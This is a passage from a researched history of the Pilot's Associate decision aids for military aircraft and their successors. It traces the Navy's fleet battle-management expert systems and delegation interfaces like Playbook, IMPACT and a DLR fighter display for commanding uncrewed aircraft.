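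The schedules of the Pilot's Associate and the F-22 did not match. In a history published by the Mitchell Institute (2022), Lockheed's programme manager recalls a 50-month competition, which Lockheed won with Boeing and General Dynamics. The Air Force announced in April 1991 that it had chosen the F-22. By May, the Pilot's Associate had completed only its first phase. The F-22 team could hardly have based its proposal on software that had not yet had its main evaluation with pilots.

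Lockheed led both the air-to-air associate and the team that won the Advanced Tactical Fighter competition, so choosing the wrong contractor can't explain why the associate wasn't fielded. McDonnell Douglas was Northrop's partner on the losing team. Once the competition was over, neither Lockheed nor McDonnell Douglas had the same reason to keep paying for half of the research.

McDonnell's use of the Navy's F/A-18 as a model for the second phase did not mean that the Navy had ordered an associate.

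Later cuts to the F-22 order made the aircraft a less attractive host for an associate. According to NDU Press (2019), the publisher of the US National Defense University, the Air Force originally planned to buy 790. Early cuts after the Cold War reduced this to 648, a defence review in 1993 lowered it to 442, and in 2009 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, ended production at 187. With fewer aircraft to share the development cost, an associate would have cost more per aircraft. If finishing and testing it had cost $500 million (an invented figure), that would have added about $0.6 million to each of 790 aircraft but $2.7 million to each of 187. Most of these cuts came too late to explain why the programme ended, but they help explain why nobody revived it for the F-22.

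The Army's programme had a similar gap between research and purchase. Miller says its goal was to develop an associate and demonstrate it in flight in a "next-generation attack/scout helicopter". That description fits the RAH-66 Comanche, which Boeing and Sikorsky were developing at the time, but the demonstration took place on an Apache. The contractors had met that goal by the end of 1999. Putting the system into service would have needed another budget and a programme office willing to take responsibility for it.

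In February 2004 the Army cancelled the Comanche, the most natural aircraft for the associate, after building only two prototypes. By then, more than four years had passed since the flights at Yuma. The cancellation can't explain why the Army did not adopt the associate during those years, or why it did not put the whole system in the Apache, which stayed in service.

Parts of the helicopter's software were more likely to be fielded than the whole system, but it isn't clear whether operational Apaches ever carried the adapted data fusion module or Boeing's Warfighter's Associate. The programme ended as the Army and its contractors were turning to uncrewed aircraft, where much of the later work on associates took place.

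The lack of a host aircraft is the only one of these explanations that fits both programmes. The evidence for it is circumstantial, since it comes from dates and stated goals rather than a recorded decision. Technical doubts and the lack of a host probably also reinforced each other, because an aircraft's managers are unlikely to commit to software that nobody knows how to certify.

### The Navy's system at Pearl Harbor

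DARPA's Strategic Computing programme did produce one military aid that went into use. The Fleet Command Center Battle Management system helped Pacific Fleet staff track ships and plan their use. Like the Pilot's Associate, it relied on expert systems, of which DARPA planned five.

The Good Science Project describes how the Navy tested it. In 1985, the team installed its computers in a room near the fleet's operational headquarters at Pearl Harbor and had a working test bed by March 1986. The test bed received the same data as the headquarters but could not affect real operations. Experienced officers and technicians tried the software there, and the developers used their comments to improve it.

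The first of the five programs, the Force Requirements Expert System, arrived in June 1986 after about two years of development. The team demonstrated it to DARPA and Navy leaders by the end of August. In 1987, the system took as little as 90 minutes to finish some jobs that had taken the staff 15 hours. It soon went into operation, helping to monitor ships in the Pacific, while the other programs stayed in testing until they were ready.

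A related system for individual ships also began as an imperfect prototype. The Navy put it on a ship in early 1986, and within a few months officers concluded from fleet exercises that a modified version would be useful. The system then went on a six-month voyage, although it could not yet run in real time.

In the Navy project, many of the researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, which helped integrate the ships' system, had no security clearance, so they could not see the real data. They worked with invented data they hoped was realistic, gave the Navy a new version of the system twice a year and waited to hear how it had performed.

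The Good Science Project gives much of the credit to the test bed and the close relationship with the Navy, and both clearly helped. But the Air Force was also keen on its system, and experienced pilots advised the Pilot's Associate teams, so enthusiasm alone can't explain the difference.

The Navy's expert systems also had much easier requirements to meet. A one-minute delay hardly matters in a planning job that takes 90 minutes, but in a cockpit it could make the advice useless. Officers at headquarters could check a doubtful answer or go back to their old method. The computers did not have to fit in an aircraft, and the software could not distract a pilot flying at 200 feet. The Navy could also put each expert system into use separately, whereas a pilot's associate is less useful in pieces because its purpose is to coordinate them.

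Language was also easier to handle at headquarters than in the cockpit. The fleet's staff could question the system through a program called IRUS, which had a vocabulary of almost 5,000 words by 1986. The associate's designers aimed for about 50 spoken commands in a noisy cockpit.

The Air Force could have copied part of the Navy's method, for instance by running an associate on recorded flights and asking pilots to judge its advice. It could also have started with one narrow aid. Gliatti attributed the navigation project's maturity to its small size and limited complexity. Six pilots who tried that system in an F-16 simulator in late 1989 wanted it to be accurate and reliable and to stay mostly in the background, a more modest role than an associate's.

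Command Post of the Future, a later DARPA project, also reached users by narrowing its scope. It began in the late 1990s with a wide range of planning, reasoning and speech tools for commanders. Brachman and colleagues report that developers and military users revised it together until only a shared visual workspace remained, which the Army adopted as its command system.

### Did the Pilot's Associate fail?

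Brachman and colleagues write that the Pilot's Associate and DARPA's autonomous land vehicle "did not succeed". They judge success by whether DARPA delivered the capability to people who would use it in combat, and by that standard their conclusion is hard to dispute. They still credit the Pilot's Associate with impressive accomplishments, particularly what Lockheed's team learned about making several expert systems work together.

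Banks and Lizza judged the programme by its goal of drawing research forward. They concluded that building such a complex system "uncovers many gaps in technology still to be addressed by the research community", and presented this as consistent with that goal. The Good Science Project largely agrees, and adds that the associate gave speech and language researchers a common problem to work on. Texas Instruments had a contract to bring the results of eight DARPA research projects, run by five groups, into later versions of the associate.

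The managers' standard is fair given DARPA's aims, but it is very easy to meet, because almost any ambitious project will uncover gaps. A harder test is whether the discoveries changed what researchers did next, and the record on that is mixed. The plan-goal graph and the work on intent led to further systems, but DARPA itself moved from large integrated systems towards separate technologies.

Brachman and colleagues say one could argue that the lack of a big success started a mild "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest. The two fighter contracts were a small part of Strategic Computing's budget, so the associate could have been at most one of several disappointments.

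However, the Air Force had wanted a system that could help fly missions and did not get one. The programme can reasonably count as useful research for DARPA but a failed acquisition for the Air Force.

### From cockpits to satellites and refineries

The people who had worked on the associates soon looked for other uses for the idea. In *From pilot's associate to satellite controller's associate*, Neyland, Lizza and Merkel (1992) proposed applying it to satellite control, both for routine commands and for diagnosing faults in orbit or on the ground. They drew parallels between the pilot's job and the satellite controller's but did not offer a particular design.

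Honeywell led a group that included the seven largest US petrochemical companies and two software firms, with a government-backed programme of $16.6 million over three and a half years. The group planned a system called AEGIS (Abnormal Event Guidance and Information System) to help plant operators deal with "abnormal situations", meaning disturbances that the automatic controls can't correct. According to Cochran and colleagues, preventable losses from these situations cost the US economy at least $20 billion a year.

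The researchers compared the two settings in detail. Some of their estimates were:

| | Military associates | Petrochemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Main users | 1 or 2 | 5 to 15 |
| Physical variables to monitor | Hundreds | Thousands, up to about 10,000 |
| Time for a critical decision | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to hours |
| Acceptable initial cost | Perhaps $10 million | Perhaps $10,000 to $1 million |
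| Authority of the software | The pilot is in charge | Depends on the situation, company policy and the operator |

The outcome of a correction is easier to predict in a refinery than in combat, because no adversary is trying to defeat the operators. But no two plants are alike, so Honeywell would have to produce a different associate for each one, at a small fraction of the military price. This ruled out copying the military associates' architecture of closely coordinated, custom-built modules. Cochran and colleagues instead planned an open system in which separate applications could share information and plants could use standard commercial components.

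They did borrow the Cockpit Information Manager's method of matching displays to tasks, almost unchanged. If a pump fails, for example, the operator at the console may need the pressure trend across the whole unit, while a worker beside the pump needs to know which valve to close.

Honeywell's researchers also hoped to bring ideas back to the cockpit. They thought an open architecture could make military associates cheaper to build and easier to update. They also wanted aircraft designers to adopt the control room's rule that each new function must fit into one consistent interface, because cockpits had gained a separate interface with almost every new device.

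## From inferring intent to giving tasks: interfaces for uncrewed vehicles

The associates could infer a pilot's goal from a turn, a switch setting or a radio call. An operator in charge of several uncrewed aircraft isn't flying any of them, so the software has much less evidence of their goal. The obvious alternative is for the operator to state it. A *delegation interface* lets a person give automation a task at a chosen level of detail, as a supervisor instructs a subordinate.

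For one person to control several uncrewed aircraft, the way they were operated had to change. According to *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002), each uncrewed aircraft then flying over Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five people, who often steered it or its sensors with a joystick. DARPA wanted one person to control five or more uncrewed combat aircraft in a realistic simulation. At the existing rate, five aircraft would have needed 20 to 25 people.

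### Where the helicopter software went

Aviation Week reported that when the Army's contract ended, the Army and Boeing were passing the results on to Boeing's Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle programme. The year after the Yuma tests, Lopez reported in Flight International that Boeing officials said the associate would be part of the ground control station. The operator would use it to plan routes and to plan and carry out missions. Some of the automation might later go on the aircraft to let it respond instantly to an event such as a missile launch.

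In the ground station, the software would advise a person, as it had in the helicopter, but on the aircraft it would have to act without waiting for anyone. Defense Industry Daily's *Ride on the Ray*, a history of Boeing's X-45 combat aircraft, explains that enemy jamming was almost certain around the intended targets, so the aircraft needed some ability to make decisions as a backup.

Boeing built and flew the X-45, but it never entered service. Plans called for its control station to use the associate's software, but no public account appears to confirm that it did.

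Lopez also reported strong support for the associate in the Army's Apache office. The Army's programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel George Dimitrov, said the office planned to fit the system to helicopters rebuilt under a third multi-year contract. The Army wanted to install it in a batch of 218 Apaches starting in 2007. The associate therefore had a possible host aircraft for a time, which weakens the argument that it was never fielded for lack of one. But the installation was about seven years away, and it isn't clear that any of those helicopters received it.

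The software did reach uncrewed aircraft by another route. Miller and Dorneich describe a "direct lineage" from the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate to the Warfighter's Associate, the Mobile Commander's Associate and a project called the Hunter Standoff Killer Team. The Army put the Warfighter's Associate in an Apache Longbow and the Mobile Commander's Associate in a command version of the Black Hawk. Both used decision aids from the helicopter programme to help their crews control a Hunter, a fixed-wing uncrewed aircraft. Miller and Dorneich also wrote in 2006, citing the contractor ISX, that associate technology was going into the F-22, but they did not name any functions.

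The fighter programme also had successors. Norman Geddes, who had worked on Lockheed's plan-goal graph, presented a paper in 1998 on decision aids for coordinating several uncrewed tactical aircraft. In *A UAV Pilot's Associate*, Cox (2009) cited that work and proposed an associate for pilots on the ground. Cox argued that these pilots also had to make critical decisions under stress, even if they were thousands of miles from the aircraft.

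All these systems still advised or assisted a crew. Meanwhile, Christopher Miller, who had helped design the helicopter's Cockpit Information Manager (CIM), was working on a different relationship between the person and the software.

### What Playbook kept from the helicopter

Miller and his colleagues at Honeywell and Smart Information Flow Technologies named their delegation interface Playbook, after the book of set moves that a sports team learns. In American football, the quarterback calls a move by name and every player knows roughly what to do. In Playbook, a *play* is a named, predefined way of doing a task, which an operator can call and then adjust.

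The two projects overlapped in people and time. Harry Funk helped with the CIM and co-wrote the 2002 Playbook paper with three others. Miller was already writing about "tasking interfaces" for uncrewed combat aircraft in 1999, the year his paper on the helicopter appeared. The 2002 paper does not mention the helicopter programme, so the best evidence of what Miller carried over is the similarity of the designs.

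The clearest similarity is that Playbook, like the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, has a single task model shared by the operator, the planning software and the displays. Such models had already helped the associates' engineers and pilots understand one another. In Playbook, the operator also uses the model's terms to give orders.

Miller and colleagues therefore modelled what the vehicles could do, rather than what a person does, as human-factors specialists usually would, because the operator would be commanding the vehicles' tasks. Playbook also uses its model in the opposite direction, working out the vehicles' actions from the task, whereas the helicopter's software worked out the task from the crew's actions.

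The helicopter's task-awareness buttons were a step in this direction. Miller and Dorneich describe them as a way for a pilot to tell the associate, in effect, that there would be no attack and that it should stop trying to help with one. The pilot used a button to correct a wrong guess, whereas a Playbook operator gives the instruction first, so the software has much less to infer.

### From calling a play to flying it

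Miller and colleagues built their first version for planning missions on the ground, with simulated uncrewed F-16s. It worked in six steps:

1. The operator calls a play. The prototype had three: Interdiction, Airfield Denial and Suppress Enemy Air Defenses.
2. The operator supplies the details that the play requires. For Airfield Denial, these are the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, which the operator marks on a map.
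3. The operator adds as much other detail as he or she wants, such as which aircraft to use or whether they should fly in formation.
4. A planner checks the plan so far. It can grey out options that earlier choices have made impossible, and it reports problems such as a target beyond the aircraft's range.
5. The operator presses "Finish Plan", and the planner fills in everything that is still open without changing what the operator specified. The operator can then review the plan and withdraw earlier choices.
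6. A separate program receives the plan and adjusts it from moment to moment during the mission, while the control software flies the aircraft.

An operator could produce a workable Airfield Denial plan with as few as five selections, presumably the play and its four required points.

Such a short instruction is enough because the task model defines the rest of the play. A Ground Attack, for example, must include a flight in, an attack and a flight out. It may also include suppressing the enemy's defences with artillery, a decoy or an extra attack. The planner breaks each large task into smaller ones until it reaches steps that the other software can carry out, checking limits such as fuel and deadlines as it does so.

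A plan that specified every detail would be no use before take-off. Miller and colleagues give the example of setting the flaps to 3.17 degrees at a particular hundredth of a second. The need for this setting can be determined only a fraction of a second beforehand. A good plan therefore leaves many choices open. But the designers often required the person to make certain choices, such as the target, even when the planner could have made them.

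The same task model can support different interfaces. A senior commander with many aircraft might give only broad tasks, while a captain might check every step. A pilot in flight could quickly tell an uncrewed wingman to "Reconnoiter" a particular area, but would give up control over the path and speed, which the wingman would choose.

In 2002, Miller and colleagues had not yet tested whether any of this helped operators, because they lacked a realistic enough simulation. Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues later tested a delegation interface with people who supervised teams of robots in a game called RoboFlag. They found that the interface improved the overall performance of people and robots.

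### Five ways to give a task

Miller's *Delegation Architectures* distinguishes five ways to delegate, each giving the subordinate a different duty. The examples here are for an operator who wants pictures of a bridge.

| Method | Example | What the software must do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Get me a current picture of the bridge." | Achieve the goal by any available means, or report that it can't |
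| Full or partial plan | "Send an aircraft over the bridge and photograph it." | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
| Prohibition | "Don't fly over the village." | Avoid the action or situation, or report that it can't |
| Requirement | "Approach through the northern valley." | Include the action or result, or report that it can't |
| Priorities | "Staying hidden matters more than speed." | Choose the option that best fits the priorities |

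A goal and a plan that can sound almost the same have different consequences when something goes wrong. Suppose cloud covers the bridge. If the software was given a plan, it is finished once the aircraft has flown over and taken its pictures, even if they show only cloud, whereas a goal requires it to try something else, such as a lower pass or a radar image.

Miller's early prototypes supported plans and requirements. He thought prohibitions would need only a fairly small change, but goals would need a different task model, because Playbook's model listed actions and left their purposes implicit. He suggested Geddes's plan-goal graph. Lockheed's software had traced such a graph upward from a pilot's actions to the goal behind them. An operator could instead pick a goal, and the planner could work down the graph to the actions.

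Priorities are useful when a supervisor has to give instructions long before anyone knows the exact situation. Miller calls a set of priorities a *policy*. Each statement in a policy gives a value to a condition, and the software compares options by adding up the values that apply to each.

In an invented example, one route reaches the bridge in 15 minutes but exposes the aircraft to view, and a hidden route takes 35 minutes. The software adds one point for each minute and 30 points for being seen, then chooses the route with the lower score. The exposed route scores 15 + 30 = 45 and the hidden one 35, so it chooses the hidden route. If the operator reduces the penalty for being seen to 10 points, the exposed route scores 25 and the software chooses it instead. The operator determines the route by setting the penalties, without picking it directly.

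Miller's group used policies in two other systems, one that allocated radio capacity on a battlefield according to a commander's priorities and one for airline dispatchers dealing with disruptions. Both were separate from Playbook, so no single prototype offered all five methods.

### One surveillance play at two levels of detail

*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) describes a surveillance play called "Overfly target", which includes launching an aircraft, flying it to the target through a series of waypoints, and photographing the target.

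The bridge can serve as the target, with invented numbers. It is 40 kilometres from the base. Every aircraft flies 2 kilometres a minute and needs 5 minutes to take the pictures, and then it has to return to base. Three aircraft are available:

| Aircraft | Position | Flying time left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the air, 20 km from the bridge | 30 minutes |
| 2 | In the air, 30 km from the bridge | 55 minutes |
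| 3 | At the base, 5 minutes from take-off | 180 minutes |

In the short call, the operator selects "Overfly target" and clicks on the bridge. Aircraft 1 is closest, but it would need 10 minutes to get there, 5 to take the pictures and 20 to return, a total of 35 minutes, and it has fuel for only 30. Aircraft 2 needs 15 + 5 + 20 = 40 minutes, which is within its limit. The planner therefore chooses aircraft 2, which flies the direct route to the bridge.

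**The detailed call.** The operator knows that people in a village on the direct route would hear the aircraft and warn the enemy, so the operator calls the same play but specifies aircraft 2 and requires it to use the northern valley both ways. The valley adds 20 kilometres, or 10 minutes, each way. Aircraft 2 would need 25 + 5 + 30 = 60 minutes and has only 55.

The planner has to report this problem instead of dropping the valley or switching to another aircraft without telling the operator. The operator could let it choose aircraft 3, which has plenty of fuel but would not reach the bridge for 35 minutes, or require the valley only on the way in, since secrecy matters less once the pictures are taken. With the second option, aircraft 2 would reach the bridge in 25 minutes and need 25 + 5 + 20 = 50 minutes in total.

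The extra detail delays the pictures by 10 minutes and takes more of the operator's time, but it lets the aircraft arrive without warning the enemy. The planner could not have made that tradeoff by itself because it had no information about the village.

The operator also has to decide how much authority to give the software with a task. Miller (2005) lists seven levels. At the top, the software acts without reporting back. Further down, it must report what it has done, allow the operator to override it, or wait for approval. At the lower levels, it only recommends a plan or comments on the operator's own plan. At the lowest level, it has no role.

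Different parts of one play can have different levels. The software might need approval to launch an aircraft, have full authority over the route, and only recommend how to photograph the target. The helicopter crews had set limits like these before take-off through permitted allocations.

Playbook itself had been less flexible. In the versions built by 2005, the planner could generally make any plan within the operator's instructions, and it submitted the plan for approval either before or while carrying it out. In the second case, the aircraft could already be flying to the bridge when the operator objected.

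### Who should change the division of work

In the 1994 workshop's terms, Playbook is "adaptable" automation because the operator assigns the tasks, while the helicopter's CIM was mainly "adaptive" because it made decisions automatically within limits the crew set.

Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, argue for adaptable automation. They say that people rarely have as much flexibility with automation as when they delegate to other people, and that more flexibility should help operators understand the situation, balance their workload, use automation when appropriate, and accept it.

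The argument depends on the operator staying involved. A person who assigned a task knows that the automation is doing it and roughly what to expect. If the software takes over a task because it estimates that the person is busy, the person may not notice or may not understand why.

Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, adds that an explicit instruction gives the operator a standard for judging the software. If an aircraft misses the valley, the operator knows that something has gone wrong and can look for the cause. With inferred intent, the same failure could mean that the software flew badly or that it misunderstood what the operator wanted.

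The main objection is that giving instructions takes time and attention, which are scarcest when help is most valuable. Miller accepts that there is a cost. Calling a play is very quick, but adding detail takes longer, and reviewing or negotiating a plan takes longer still. The share of the operator's time this uses is:

share of time = number of aircraft × time per instruction / time between instructions

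Suppose one person controls five aircraft and each needs a new task every 10 minutes. If calling a play takes 10 seconds, the calls use about 8 per cent of the operator's time. If each call takes 90 seconds because the operator has to specify details, they use 75 per cent, which is too much for someone who is also flying an aircraft. Plays therefore save work only if the operator can usually accept the planner's choices.

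Some events, such as an attack by several missiles at once, leave no time for even a short call. An operator can authorise an emergency response beforehand, but the software then has to detect the emergency by itself.

Experiments also support letting the machine start the change. In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) report experiments in which people supervised several uncrewed vehicles while doing other tasks, and conclude that adaptive automation can improve performance, balance workload and help operators understand the situation. Parasuraman was also arguing for delegation that year, so he evidently considered the two approaches compatible.

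*Teaming with Technology*, a review of adaptive automation in industry, finds that such automation reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance and safety. Trust was healthier when the automation changed in response to a visible event or the person's condition, and when the person could see the change and quickly override it. Switching that was badly timed or hard to understand could damage trust. These findings support Miller and Parasuraman's concern about changes that people can't see or understand, but they don't support a general preference for operator-directed automation.

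Telling the software what to do also doesn't protect the operator from a bad plan. Parasuraman and his colleagues describe a battlefield simulation by Rovira and others, in which people had to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly unit to attack it. One aid listed the possible pairings with facts such as distances. Three others made recommendations, one as a ranked list, one as the top three choices and one as a single best choice. The recommendations were correct 80 or 60 per cent of the time.

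Correct recommendations made people faster and more accurate. When the recommendations were wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation, but not with the plain list of facts. It fell further with the more reliable aid, probably because people had less reason to check it. The experiment did not involve uncrewed vehicles, but the danger applies to Playbook's planner, because an operator who has approved 20 good plans may not read the next one carefully.

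A plan can also follow the instructions exactly and still be wrong. Miller (2014) uses the word "backplane" for the goals and rules that people share but don't state. For example, a football captain doesn't have to tell players not to shoot their opponents. Uncrewed aircraft have a few such rules built in, such as returning to a set point if they lose the control signal, but they lack most of what a human pilot would take for granted. In the short call about the bridge, a human pilot might have guessed that the pictures were secret and avoided the village, but the planner chose the direct route because nobody had ruled it out.

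Miller concludes that a play's brevity depends on such assumptions, and that they can produce unexpected results. Delegation therefore still requires the software to interpret the operator correctly, as intent estimation did with the pilot, but the operator must also understand what the software will assume.

### Playbook beyond the first prototype

The US Air Force later used play-calling in IMPACT, a prototype control station that lets one person command uncrewed vehicles in the air, on the ground and on the water. Frost, Ruff and Behymer cite Miller and his colleagues as the source of the method in *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (2022).

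An IMPACT operator defending a base might call a play to watch a building from the air. One program recommends a vehicle based on its travel time and fuel. Another calculates the best route around any no-fly zones. A third monitors the play and warns the operator if, for example, the aircraft will arrive late. The operator doesn't have to instruct each program separately.

Operators also had to remember which plays belonged to which job. Frost and colleagues tested a display called the Task Manager with 24 people, half of whom worked with a human teammate and half with an autonomous one. On a five-point scale, the participants rated it 4.46 for putting tasks in the right order and 4.42 for making the next steps clear. But they wanted to see a task's progress without opening another window, and they wanted a clearer link between each task and the plays they had called for it. The designers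 then gave each task and its plays the same colour, but had not yet tested the new version.

Calling a play may take only seconds, but the operator then has to keep track of it until it ends, which is work that Playbook's six steps don't include. With several plays running, an operator could easily forget why one of the aircraft is circling a particular building.

Researchers have also applied plays to a pilot's own aircraft. Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa tested a Playbook interface with 20 pilots for single-pilot operations, in which one pilot makes the decisions and shares the work with an autonomous teammate. The pilots could call plays and change them as the flight developed. They preferred the Playbook interface because it let them collaborate better with the teammate. Dorneich also co-wrote the 2002 Playbook paper.

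In interviews, the pilots said the teammate also had to communicate in a human-like way to support their decisions. Tokadlı and colleagues list communication, coordination, cooperation and cognition as the skills such a teammate needs. A play lets the pilot give an order efficiently, but a good copilot also asks questions, raises doubts and reports surprises. The pilots' preference is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they flew more safely or made better decisions.

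### Giving tasks from a fighter cockpit

In a current German design, the operator is again a fighter pilot. Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026), in *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, describe a display for managing several uncrewed aircraft while flying. The three, who work at DLR, developed the design with several fighter pilots in 2025. They expect managing the other aircraft to become a main part of a fighter pilot's job.

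The pilot sets objectives and priorities, and a planner proposes a complete plan for all the aircraft. The display summarises each plan at three levels. The top level shows the expected chance of success. The second shows two figures, one for how well the plan meets the objectives and one for risk. The third has icons for details such as timing and the danger to each group of aircraft. Each icon is grey when all is well, yellow for a moderate problem and red for a serious one, and the pilot can click on it for more information.

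In one example, a plan scores 60 per cent for meeting its objectives, has a risk of 80 per cent and gets an overall score of 40 per cent. The overall score is consistent with averaging 60 and 20 (100 minus the risk). If that is the method, a plan that meets every objective with a risk of 100 per cent would still score 50 per cent. The pilot therefore needs to see the figures for objectives and risk as well as the overall score.

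Ernst and colleagues illustrate the display with an example in which eight uncrewed aircraft attack an airfield. A missile site unexpectedly appears near the runway, and the current plan's score drops. The planner offers two alternatives, which the pilot can compare side by side on the map and on a timeline. One plan might complete more tasks but put more aircraft at risk. The pilot has to choose between them because which plan is better depends on how much the mission is worth.

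Fighter pilots had helped with the design but had not yet evaluated it when the paper appeared in February 2026. In earlier tests of similar displays, airline and drone pilots could identify abnormal conditions accurately. Those tests support the use of coloured icons, but they don't show whether a fighter pilot has time to compare two plans for eight aircraft in combat.

Several older ideas recur in this design. The pilot gives the aircraft objectives instead of steering them, as in Playbook. When a new missile site appears, the software detects the problem and proposes another plan, as McDonnell's associate did. The pilot sees separate scores as well as an overall one, much as the helicopter's crew saw nine scores for a combat position. The planner does more without being asked than the one in the first Playbook prototype, so in that respect the design is closer to an associate.

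None of this proves that the design derives from the American systems. Ernst and colleagues cite neither Playbook nor the associates. They base their display on earlier DLR work and on the *abstraction hierarchy*, Jens Rasmussen's method for describing a system from its overall purpose down to its physical parts. DLR helped develop CAMA, the German associate for transport aircraft, but that alone doesn't show that the two designs are connected.

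The origins of another approach, task-based guidance, are easier to trace. In this approach, a pilot assigns high-level tasks to software agents on board uncrewed aircraft. *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments* draws on both the delegation research and the German work on associates. It cites Miller and Parasuraman for the principle that the person and the automation must share an understanding of the task, and it uses design patterns by Axel Schulte and two colleagues. Miller and Dorneich count Schulte's work with Reiner Onken among the international associate efforts.

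German researchers have also combined the two approaches in a helicopter simulator, where the crew operates several uncrewed aircraft while an associate estimates the crew's workload and upcoming tasks. Onken and Schulte say such an associate should leave the crew alone for as long as possible, then direct their attention to the most urgent task, then make the situation manageable again. It should take over a task only as a last resort, when the crew can't do it and the consequences of failure would be too serious.

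The DLR display is at least as likely to share a source with Miller's work as to derive directly from it. Miller wrote in 2005 that he had deliberately taken the terms "abstraction" and "aggregation" from Rasmussen and Kim Vicente, whose work Ernst and colleagues also cite.
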